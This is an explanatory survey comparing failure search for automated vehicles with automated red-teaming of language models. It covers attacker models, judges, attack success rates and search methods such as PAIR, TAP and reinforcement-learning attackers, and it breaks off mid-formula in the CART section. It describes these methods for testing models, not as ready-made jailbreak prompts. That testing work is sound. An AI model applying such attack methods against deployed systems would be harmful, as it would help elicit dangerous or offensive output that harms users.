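# Searching for failures in driving systems and in language models: methods, diversity, realism and real-world frequency

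## What do driving falsification and language-model red-teaming have in common?

Falsification is the search for an input, or a sequence of events, that makes a system violate a stated requirement. To falsify an automated vehicle, engineers use a program that varies the traffic, the weather or the sensor noise in a simulator until the simulated car hits something. Automated red-teaming applies a similar search to language models, the systems behind chatbots. An algorithm or another model does the work that people used to do, writing prompts until the tested model produces insults aimed at its user, private data or instructions for making a poison.

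Both fields turned to automated search because other ways of finding failures were inadequate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers cars, aircraft and other machines controlled by software. Real-world tests can be too dangerous during development, mathematical proof does not scale to large neural networks, and a mature system may fail extremely rarely. Testers therefore treat the system as a black box, feeding in inputs and observing the outputs. Developers of language models at first relied on people to write test prompts, but people overlook some failures. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, yet had to withdraw it in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues,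 2022) begins with that case and proposes using one language model to write tests for another.

### A common notation

The system under test is the driving system or language model in which testers are looking for failures. The input, *x*, is everything they vary around it. For a car, *x* is usually a sequence, because a crash develops over several seconds. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, a plain-language companion to the survey, lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as typical parts of *x*. Engineers call these disturbances. For a language model, *x* is a prompt, or the user's side of a longer conversation.

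A failure test *f(x)* returns 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 otherwise. Engineers often write the test in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. For example, Corso and colleagues give the requirement that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A computer can check a simulated flight against this requirement without any judgement call.

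The last component is the exposure model, *p(x)*, a probability distribution over the situations or inputs the system will meet in real use. Engineers build it from recorded data or expert knowledge. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images during landing, in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. Their *x* consisted of two numbers, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. They centred the angle on three degrees with a small spread and made short distances more likely than long ones, and they note that historical flight data could supply a more accurate model.

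The failure probability follows directly:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x)$$

In words: take every input on which the system fails, and add up how probable those inputs are. (Where inputs vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.)

### Finding a failure and measuring how often failures happen

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks: finding any *x* with *f(x)* = 1 (falsification), finding the failing *x* with the largest *p(x)* (most-likely failure analysis), and estimating *P*<sub>fail</sub> (failure probability estimation). Falsification doesn't require an exposure model. Most-likely failure analysis uses *p(x)* only to rank failures, so the model only has to order them correctly. Failure probability estimation requires the actual values of *p(x)* over the whole region where the system fails.

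An answer to the falsification question does not settle the probability of failure, as a made-up example shows. Suppose cars approach a crossing 100,000 times. On 90,000 approaches nobody is there, on 9,890 a pedestrian crosses in daylight, on 100 a pedestrian crosses on a clear night, and on 10 someone steps out from behind a parked van at night in fog. Version A of the driving software hits the pedestrian only in the fog, while version B also hits the pedestrian on clear nights. A search that targets the hardest conditions will return the same fog collision for both versions, even though version A fails on 10 approaches in 100,000 and version B fails on 110, eleven times as many.

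Running the search for longer does not fix this. If 40 of 50 simulations end in the fog collision, that 80% depends on which conditions the search simulated, so it does not estimate how often the car would crash. The most likely failure is more informative because it differs between the versions: it is the fog collision for version A and the clear-night collision for version B. Its probability is also a lower bound on the total failure probability, but the total can be much higher. If a version C failed in a hundred different ways, each once in 100,000 approaches, its failure probability would be one in a thousand, a hundred times the probability of its most likely failure.

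Moss and colleagues point out that properly estimating the failure probability also produces a distribution of failures, from which one can take both an example and the most probable case. Even so, the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, lists falsification and failure probability estimation as distinct techniques. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, make the same distinction for attacks on language models, where "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability".

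A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret for the same reason. Stanford AI Lab's list of unsolved problems includes how sure one can then be that the system is safe. Perez and colleagues accept such a result as evidence of low risk, but only on the distribution of cases tested, which the testers' own generator produced.

### Red-teaming in the same terms

Red-teaming is older and broader than its automated form, and people can do it entirely by hand. *STAR* (2024) follows the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, in defining it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

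Perez and colleagues automate red-teaming in three steps. A language model generates a test input *x*, the model under test writes a reply *y*, and a classifier decides from *x* and *y* whether the reply is harmful. The model that writes the inputs is called the attacker model, and the model or classifier that decides is called the judge. These roles have stayed the same since. For example, *CART* (2026) has a Challenger, a Target and a Judge, and uses the result of each test to choose the next.

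The main result reported in red-teaming is usually the attack success rate, the share of test inputs in a run that produce a failure. Moss and colleagues compute the same fraction for driving, failures divided by evaluations, and call it the failure rate. They use it to score how well a method *falsifies*, and they measure the accuracy of a probability estimate separately. The distinction matters because both fractions depend on the proposal distribution *q(x)*, from which the test cases are drawn. An attack success rate estimates the sum of *q(x) f(x)*, whereas the failure probability weights the same failures by *p(x)* and is the sum of *p(x) f(x)*.

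Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. When the attacker model simply continued a list of questions to ask someone, 18,444 of its half a million questions (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning had trained the attacker to provoke such replies, more than 40% of its questions drew one from the same chatbot.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate means little until someone states which harmful goals the attacker pursues, under what conditions, and how many tries count as one attack. For example, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for one attack and 0.31 for another on the same model. The 0.89 counted a goal as met if the best of 392 sampled replies was harmful, while the 0.31 was based on a single reply. A prompt that draws a harmful reply only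 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries, so the gap is little evidence of which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where the testers want examples and claim no rate. This kind of red-teaming is falsification, and is useful without an exposure model.

The judge is also less reliable than a formula based on distances between aircraft. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, so the measured failure rates are 0.60 and 0.46.

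With those reservations, the vocabularies line up as follows.

| Role | Driving | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Driving system in a simulator | Language model with its settings and instructions |
| Input *x* | Road users' movements, weather, sensor noise over time | Prompt or conversation |
| Source of test inputs | Search algorithm, often called the adversary | Attacker model or another search algorithm |
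| Failure test | Collision check or formal requirement | Judge |
| Share of tests that fail | Failure rate | Attack success rate |
| Exposure model *p(x)* | Distribution of traffic situations | Distribution of what users will send |

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies adaptive stress testing, a method from the table's driving column, to language models. The method searches a simulator for the most probable path to failure. *ASTPrompter* uses it to train an attacker model, which earns reward when the text that follows its prompt is unsafe, and also when the prompt itself is probable. In a driving study, the probability is how likely events on the road are, whereas here it is how likely the tested model would have been to write the prompt itself. This measures how typical the prompt is of the model's own output, but not how often users send it. That frequency belongs in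 the bottom row of the table, which language-model testers have the most trouble filling in.

### Randomness in the inputs and in the outputs

The columns match except in the role of randomness. Corso and colleagues assume that the system and its environment are fixed, so the same disturbances always lead to the same outcome and *f(x)* is either 0 or 1. A language model in normal use picks each word, or fragment of a word, at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another.

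So each prompt has a failure probability of its own. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability: the probability that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour when the model's answer is sampled once. Writing it as *e(x)*, the failure probability becomes

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\, e(x)$$

where *p(x)* covers which prompts arrive and *e(x)* covers how often each one fails.

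*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the second factor can hide. The researchers gave five openly available models of modest size 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trick wording. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always taking the most probable next word, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) makes the general point that a refusal shows that one particular answer was safe, but not how much probability the model gives to other answers.

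Researchers often remove one source of randomness to study the other. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) make the model deterministic and ask how often an input drawn from an exactly specified distribution triggers a chosen output. Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and ask how often the answers fail. Both report "the probability of a rare failure", but the two numbers are not interchangeable.

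Suppose chatbot A always fails on one incoming prompt in a thousand and never on the rest, while chatbot B fails one time in a thousand on every prompt. Both have a failure probability of 0.001, so a tester who draws fresh prompts at random and reads one answer to each cannot tell them apart. Sending the same prompt a thousand times can reveal the difference. With chatbot B, any prompt repeated that often has about a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. With chatbot A, repetition produces a harmful answer only if the prompt is one of the bad ones. The repairs also differ, because a search could find the specific prompts that make chatbot A fail, whereas chatbot B has no such prompts.

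Moss and colleagues test a decision-making system in which the same input can lead to success or failure, so chance is not unique to language models. In principle, an engineer testing either kind of system can count the random seed as part of *x*, which makes *f(x)* either 0 or 1 again. A better reason to keep the two factors separate is that developers know much more about one than the other. They can sample as many answers to a prompt as their budget allows, and can even compute the probability of a particular answer, but they can't query the world's users in that way. Jones and colleagues assume that their test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use, and Angell and colleagues leave a model of ordinary users' prompts to future work.

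This raises several questions. How do the searches find failures in each kind of system, and what changes when they run over text? How many distinct problems do a hundred failures represent? When could a failure found by search happen in real use? For driving, importance sampling can reweight such failures to estimate an expected crash rate, provided that the exposure model is sound. Can we do something similar for a language model when nobody has a trustworthy *p(x)*? And should failures be weighted by their natural frequency if some users are actively trying to cause them?

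## How does search find failures in a driving system?

The failure test *f(x)* alone is a poor guide for a search because it doesn't measure how close a run came to failure. If a simulated car passes a pedestrian at ten metres in one run and at ten centimetres in the next, *f(x)* is 0 both times, although the second scenario is the better place to look for a crash. Engineers therefore compute a second number that changes gradually as the car comes closer to failing. The search tries small changes to the scenario and keeps those that move this number towards failure.

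### Scores that guide the search

The simplest score is the smallest distance between the car and anything it might hit. This score ignores speed, so a car that creeps towards a pedestrian and stops a metre away gets the same score as one that passes a metre away at 50 kilometres per hour.

Time to collision takes speed into account by dividing the gap by the rate at which it is closing. A 20-metre gap leaves two seconds if it closes at 10 metres per second and ten seconds if it closes at 2 metres per second. If the gap is constant or growing, the time to collision is infinite and the search has no slope to follow, so it needs another score, such as distance.

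Many requirements also contain conditions. Sorokin and Kerscher (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, tested an automated valet parking system, which drives a car into a parking space by itself. It must stay at least 0.8 metres from other objects whenever the car is moving, and the testers counted any speed above 0.1 metres per second as moving. Temporal logic can express such a rule, and a rule in temporal logic has a numerical robustness: a number that is positive when the run satisfies the rule, negative when the run violates it, and close to zero when the outcome was close. For the parking rule, with *d* as the distance and *v* as the speed at time *t*, the robustness is

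$$\rho = \min_t \; \max(0.1 - v_t,\; d_t - 0.8)$$

At each moment the car can comply by either standing still or keeping its distance, so the formula takes the larger of the two margins. It then takes the smallest of these values over the run, because the rule must always hold.

Suppose the car is 1.2 metres from a pedestrian while driving at 0.5 metres per second, and then 0.5 metres away and standing still. The margins are 0.4 and 0.1, so ρ is 0.1 and the run passes. If the car were still rolling at 0.3 metres per second at the second moment, ρ would be −0.2 and the run would fail. Braking slightly later lowers ρ, even in runs that pass. One weakness is that the formula compares metres with metres per second, so someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Another is that only the worst moment counts, so changes elsewhere in the run don't affect the score.

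### Adaptive stress testing

A search that minimises robustness returns the worst violation it can find, however improbable. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that some failure is almost always reachable. For instance, an oncoming driver can swerve into the car's lane too late for any driving system to avoid a crash. Their method instead looks for the most probable path to a failure.

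Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each time step, an agent observes the current state, chooses an action that leads to the next state, and receives a reward. The agent learns to maximize the total reward. Here, the agent controls the environment. The state is the simulated scene, and an action is a set of disturbances for one time step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The driving system runs inside the simulator and reacts as it normally would. Because the disturbances include everything random, replaying them reproduces the run.

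Lee and colleagues define the reward for disturbance *x* in state *s* as

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

*R<sub>E</sub>* is a fixed reward of zero or more, and *d* is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure. The last line steers the search toward probable failures. The method assumes that disturbances at different times are independent, so the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances. Adding the logarithms of those probabilities gives the logarithm of the path's probability, so among paths that end in failure, the most probable one earns the largest total reward.

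*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car driving at 25 miles per hour towards a pedestrian crossing. At each step the search chose the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and four errors in the sensors' measurements of position and velocity. The exposure model for each of these was a bell curve centred on zero, so on average the pedestrian walks at a steady pace and the sensors are right. The reward was 0 if the run ended in a collision. Otherwise it was −10,000, minus another 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end.

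Three made-up paths of equal length show how such a reward ranks candidates. If disturbances follow a bell curve, a disturbance of *z* standard deviations adds −*z*²/2 to the path's log-probability, apart from a constant that is the same for all three paths.

| Path | Departures from a steady walk | Outcome | Reward using log-probability | Reward using the proxy of Koren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
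| Drift | 1 standard deviation at each of four steps | Collision | −2 | −2.8 |
| Lunge | 4 standard deviations at one step | Collision | −8 | −1.6 |
| Steady walk | None | Car stops 3 metres away | −13,000 | −13,000 |

The drift scores higher than the lunge on log-probability because it is about 400 times (*e*⁶) as probable. The steady walk is more probable than either, but nobody gets hit, so the penalty puts it last. The penalty has to be large to do this. If it were only the miss distance of three metres, the steady walk would score −3 and beat the lunge, and a search that had found only those two paths would return the harmless one.

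The last column reverses the order of the two collisions. Koren and colleagues replaced the log-probability with −log(1 + *M*), where *M* is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its average. This proxy adds little penalty when a large disturbance gets larger, so it favours a single lunge over several small drifts. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer recommend a step reward proportional to the log-probability, but their crossing example subtracts *M*, under which the drift and the lunge tie at −4. The "most likely failure" that a search returns may therefore depend on which proxy for log-probability the reward uses.

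The miss distance affects the reward only when a run ends, which makes it hard for the search to learn which early moves were useful. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) adds a reward at every step equal to how much the distance has shrunk since the previous step. Moving closer and then back again gives no net reward, so the agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly approaching the car and backing away.

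### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues developed the method for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state the testers could not read. The search therefore chose random seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. One seed fixes the disturbances for one time step, so a list of seeds identifies a situation and lets the simulator return to it.

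Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of such lists by repeating four steps:

1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and follow seeds already in the tree. At each branching point, take the seed with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / n}$, where *Q* is the average total reward after choosing that seed, *N* counts visits to the branching point, *n* counts earlier choices of that seed, and *c* is a constant.
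2. From time to time, add a new random seed to the tree.
3. From there, run the simulation to its end with random seeds.
4. Add up the reward and update *Q* for every seed along the path.

The square root is large for seeds that the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search exploring. *Q* concentrates most of the search on branches that have produced high rewards so far.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18 of them. The starting positions came from a statistical model of radar data. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions. The 18% is not an accident rate, partly because the testers picked starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble.

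With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, the system instructed all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft converged without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Several other near-collisions were less useful because a pilot in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider such manoeuvres even rarer than their exposure model implies, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

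They also ran two simulators side by side on the same seeds, looking for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They found 28 such near-collision paths from 2,700 starting positions. When they searched for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, they found 39. A developer can use the same technique to look for failures that a new version of a driving system has introduced.

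Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. In the version that Koren and colleagues used, the network receives the positions and velocities in the scene and outputs an average disturbance, and the search samples disturbances around that average. After each batch of runs, training makes the disturbances that earned high rewards more likely. They compared the two solvers on three versions of the crossing:

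| Starting position | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 metres from the centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

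Deep learning found a more probable collision than tree search each time. Part of the gap arises because a seed sets all the disturbances of a time step at once, so tree search cannot keep a good pedestrian movement while removing the sensor errors that came with it. With the sensor errors set to zero, tree search's rewards improve to −71, −15 and −104, but they are still worse than deep learning's.

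The step counts are harder to compare. Koren and colleagues write that deep learning needed less than 1% of the steps tree search did, but for the pedestrian who starts 4 metres away it needed 43%. They also multiplied tree search's average over 100 runs by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. In the 4-metre case, a single tree search reached a collision after about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than deep learning took to finish. Deep learning is therefore clearly faster only in the two harder cases, and even there the multiplication exaggerates its advantage.

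The version in which the pedestrian starts 4 metres away also exposed the only fault that the developers could fix. The driving software ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road, so it reacted too late. In the other two versions, a pedestrian turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, so the choice of *f(x)* matters as much here as the choice of solver.

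Their deep-learning solver had to be retrained for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, used a network with memory that takes the starting position as an input, so one trained solver covers a range of positions, such as a car starting about 26 to 44 metres from the crossing. The network also takes its own previous disturbance as an input and no longer needs access to the simulator's internal state. Other researchers have changed the reward so that the method finds more varied failures.

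### Evolutionary search

Software engineers often use evolutionary algorithms for the same purpose. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) credits Ben Abdessalem and colleagues with pioneering this kind of search for driver-assistance systems, using several scores at once. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that testers now commonly apply search to both single driving modules and whole systems.

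An evolutionary algorithm needs each scenario as a list of numbers. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues, 2021) tested the driving software Baidu Apollo in a scene where a pedestrian crosses from the right. The list set the points along the pedestrian's path, the speeds and colours of road users, the weather and the time of day. Every entry lies between −1 and +1, and the program converts it to an actual value. For example, if the time of day can range from 7:00 to 17:00, an entry of 0.5 means 14:30.

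The algorithm starts with a random population of scenarios, simulates them all and computes a score for each. It picks small groups at random and keeps the best scenario of each group as a parent. Crossover combines two parents. For example, a rainy noon with a slow pedestrian and a dry evening with a fast one might produce a rainy evening with a fast pedestrian. Mutation then slightly changes some of the numbers in the new scenarios, which form the next generation. Ebadi and colleagues left out crossover because the order of the entries mattered and mixing two lists could break it. They relied on frequent mutation instead.

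The algorithm minimised a score equal to the distance between the car and other road users, summed over the run, minus the length of the car's journey, minus 1,000 for each accident. In 200 simulations of about ten seconds each, it found twice as many collisions as random testing, and the collisions differed slightly more from one another. But the study covers a single scene, and many of the collisions did not happen again on replay, because Apollo does not always react in the same way to the same situation. Some of the scenarios that the algorithm selected as parents may therefore have scored well only by chance.

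Adding several objectives into one score means deciding how many metres of distance an accident is worth. NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, avoids this by ranking scenarios on all objectives separately. For valet parking, the objectives are the distance to the pedestrian at the closest point, which the search tries to reduce, and the car's speed at that moment, which it tries to increase. Consider three runs:

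- Run A: 0.5 metres at 1 metre per second
- Run B: 0.7 metres at 2 metres per second
- Run C: 0.9 metres at 0.8 metres per second

Run A is both closer and faster than run C, so it dominates run C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is closer and B is faster. The runs that no other run dominates form the Pareto front. NSGA-II therefore puts A and B in the first rank and C in the second. Within a rank, it first selects runs whose scores are far from those of their neighbours, so that the population keeps a range of trade-offs between distance and speed.

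### When random testing does as well

Random testing is the natural baseline because it is simple to set up and requires no score. Sorokin and Kerscher compared it with two extended versions of NSGA-II on the parking system, varying the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment at which the pedestrian starts walking. Both versions train a classifier during the search to predict which scenarios will fail. Sorokin and Kerscher counted two failures as distinct if they fell into different cells of a grid over distance and speed. After about 1,000 simulations, the better version had found 93 distinct failures on average, the other 69 and random testing 28.

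Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, got a less favourable result for NSGA-II on a parking system with the same three variables. They simulated a dense grid of scenarios to map the failures, then measured how far each failing scenario on the map was from the nearest failure a method had found. Under the loosest of three definitions of failure, random testing covered the map better than standard NSGA-II. Under the two stricter definitions, the methods performed equally well. Adding mechanisms that promote diversity roughly halved NSGA-II's disadvantage on average across this system and one that reads handwritten digits, but NSGA-II still did not outperform random testing.

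They explain this by the shape of the Pareto front. With two objectives, the failures fill an area on a plot of distance against speed, but the Pareto front is only a curve along the edge of that area. The better the algorithm works, the more its scenarios gather near the curve, leaving the rest of the area unexplored. The two results are compatible because the grid counts different outcomes among the failures found, while the map measures how well the failing inputs are covered. The algorithms also differed, as the more successful ones used a classifier.

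Reinforcement learning has had a similar setback. Haq and colleagues, in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022), reported that their method, MORLOT, beat random testing on TransFuser, a driving system based on a neural network. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment and traced the advantage to a software setting. For random testing, the program had counted a collision only when the measured distance reached zero, although the simulator's sensors often registered contact just before that. MORLOT got credit for those contacts. Once both methods counted collisions in the same way, the average numbers of violations in four hours were nearly identical:

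| Route | MORLOT | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 |

MORLOT stores what it has learned in a table with a row for each situation. With 19 variables, most of them continuous, it almost never encountered the same situation twice, so it could learn almost nothing. Giamattei and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network and gave it a single goal, a collision with the vehicle in front. The new version caused about twice as many such collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn.

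The guiding score caused the problem on the left turn. At every step the agent received a reward of one divided by the distance between the two vehicles, plus a very large reward for a collision. It learned to steer the vehicle in front back towards the tested car, which reduced the distance but rarely led to a crash. An agent can keep collecting this reward by staying close, without ever causing a collision. Moss, Gupta and colleagues reward the agent only for getting closer, which removes this particular problem.

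In these experiments, random testing did well where failures were fairly common. It found several violations per session with TransFuser and dozens of failures in the parking system, but none in the aircraft encounters, where failures were extremely rare. A tester can check whether failures are common enough for random testing by running some random scenarios first. *Drivora* (2026) presents a test platform that connects 12 driving systems to one interface, which makes a broader check possible, but it leaves a full comparison of search methods to future work.

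Guiding scores are also in doubt for more recent driving software, because harder situations may not be more likely to cause failures. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most could pass a critical test and then fail a less critical one. They attribute this to how an autopilot chooses between manoeuvres, such as braking or carrying on, because a slightly easier situation can lead it to choose wrongly. A search that keeps making the scenario more dangerous would move away from such failures, and passing the hardest scenario would not show that the easier ones are safe.

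## How does search find failures in a language model?

For a language model, the score that guides the search usually comes from the judge. Along with its verdict, the judge can return a grade or a probability, such as a 40% chance that the reply is harmful.

After the attacker model writes a prompt and the judge scores the reply, the search method can use the score to change the attacker model itself, the wording of the next prompt or the next topic. The simplest design changes none of these, and the testers just collect the failures.

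### Sampling questions and training the attacker

Perez and colleagues used the simplest design for their first half a million questions. The attacker model picked its words at random as it continued its list, so the questions varied. The judge was a smaller language model they had trained to recognise offensive remarks in conversations.

They then built three stronger attackers from the results. The first received five of the earlier questions as examples before it wrote a new one. The program drew these examples at random with weight $e^{10r}$, where *r* is the judge's probability that the reply to the question was offensive. A question with *r* = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with *r* = 0.1. To make the second attacker, Perez and colleagues trained the model further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, using each question only once to keep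 the model's new questions varied.

The third attacker started as a copy of the second and then learned by reinforcement learning. Each question earned a reward of −log(1 − *r*), which is 0.7 when the judge considers the reply as likely to be offensive as not, and 4.6 when it is 99% sure. Training makes questions like the high-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, such an attacker can end up asking a single successful question over and over. Perez and colleagues therefore minimised a combined loss:

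$$\alpha \cdot \text{(drift from the starting model)} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{(reinforcement-learning loss)}$$

The drift term measures how far the attacker's word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A larger α keeps the questions more varied but leads to fewer offensive replies.

With α at 0.3, the lowest value tested, the attacker reached its success rate of over 40%. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, so most of its successes came from one theme. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied, and about as likely to provoke the chatbot, as questions written by paid workers for the same purpose. Of the workers' questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning attackers and 2.3% for plain sampling. Perez and colleagues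 conclude that people and models find different failures.

Changing the attacker's prompt directs the search toward other kinds of failure. In further runs, the chatbot repeated private training data and gave out real phone numbers as its own. When the attacker held a whole conversation with the chatbot, one offensive reply made later offensive replies more likely.

The stronger attackers learned from the many failures that plain sampling had found. If the chatbot had failed on only one question in a million, half a million samples would more likely than not have contained no failures to learn from.

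### Revising a prompt after each answer

Another design takes less compute because the attacker model revises its own prompts without further training. In PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, the attacker receives a goal, such as eliciting a particular answer that the tested model should refuse to give. It writes a prompt, reads the reply and the judge's score, and revises the prompt based on both. TAP, from the same year, generates several revisions of each prompt at each step and drops the unpromising ones.

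*CART* points out that both methods use their queries to improve a single attack. This suits a tester who wants to know whether a given goal can be reached, but someone still has to choose which goals to try.

Evolutionary search revises a whole population of prompts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with prompts in six categories of failure, including data theft and misuse of tools. A language model mutates them by swapping words, restructuring sentences, changing the context or strengthening the attack, but keeps the original intent. The search keeps variants that score higher or add something new.

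This search found 47 confirmed weaknesses in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. With the same number of queries, human experts found 12, fixed templates found 18, and AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method, found 23. The search's practical advantage over people may be larger than this comparison suggests, because a program can send far more queries for the same money. But results from one small model are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on larger ones.

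### Tree search over topics

Lee and colleagues used tree search on aircraft encounters to choose between random seeds for the simulator. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of search to choose between questions. A failure is a wrong answer to a question whose correct answer can be checked, so the judge only has to compare the model's reply with a reference answer.

ProbeLLM starts with questions from an existing benchmark and builds two trees. In the Macro tree, the program groups the questions asked so far by meaning, picks a typical one from each group, and tells a generator model to write a question on a new topic. In the Micro tree, the generator makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing one chemical element with another. The generator can search the web and run Python code to write questions and work out the correct answers.

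Each node in a tree is a question that the tested model has already answered. The program chooses which question to build on with the rule from the aircraft search, $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / n}$. Here *n* is the number of new questions derived from a question, *Q* is the share of them that the model got wrong, and *N* is the corresponding count for the parent node. Suppose the parent's count is 20, one question has produced 4 failures in 8 attempts, and another has produced none in 2. With *c* = 1, the second question scores higher (1.22 against 1.11) because it has been tried only twice. With *c* = 0.5, the first scores higher (0.81 against 0.61). The program applies the same rule one level up to choose between Macro and Micro.

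Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with starting questions from five benchmarks. The share of generated questions that a model got wrong ranged from 31%, for GPT-oss-20b on one benchmark, to 90%, for Llama-3.1-8B on another. They also compared ProbeLLM on Llama-3.1-8B with PAIR and with AutoDetect, another automated method for finding weaknesses:

| Starting questions | AutoDetect, wrong answers | PAIR, wrong answers | ProbeLLM, wrong answers | PAIR, final attack success |
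|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 45% | 35% | 75% | 99% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 46% | 38% | 90% | 95% |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 67% | 46% | 86% | 95% |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 38% | 44% | 71% | 90% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 56% | 40% | 78% | 94% |

PAIR looks like the weakest method in one column and nearly perfect in another. This is probably because it keeps revising a question until the model gets it wrong, so almost every chain of revisions ends in a failure even though most of the questions in the chain did not cause one. A reader who sees only "attack success" could easily rank the methods in the wrong order.

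After the search, Huang and colleagues group the failures by the question and by the kind of mistake. For each group, they give a language model a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each edge failure paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. This language model then describes what goes wrong and where the problem stops. The benchmark questions alone yielded 4 groups of failures for Llama-3.1-8B and 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ProbeLLM's questions yielded 19 and 11. A test question cost less than ten US cents on average, even in the most expensive setting.

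### CART: adaptive search against static replay

The usual alternative to search is to send a fixed set of prompts and count the failures. *CART*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, compares this approach with an adaptive method, using the same stored test cases, or seeds, for both. Static replay sends each seed's prompt unchanged. In the adaptive method, an attacker model called the Challenger receives a summary of earlier results and often a seed, then writes a new test. For example, it might test the same weakness with another profession or document format.

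CART tests each of 12 risk categories once and then concentrates on those that produce failures. It chooses between them by Thompson sampling, an old method for dividing a budget between options with unknown success rates. For each category, the program draws a random number

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(f+1,\; n-f+1)$$

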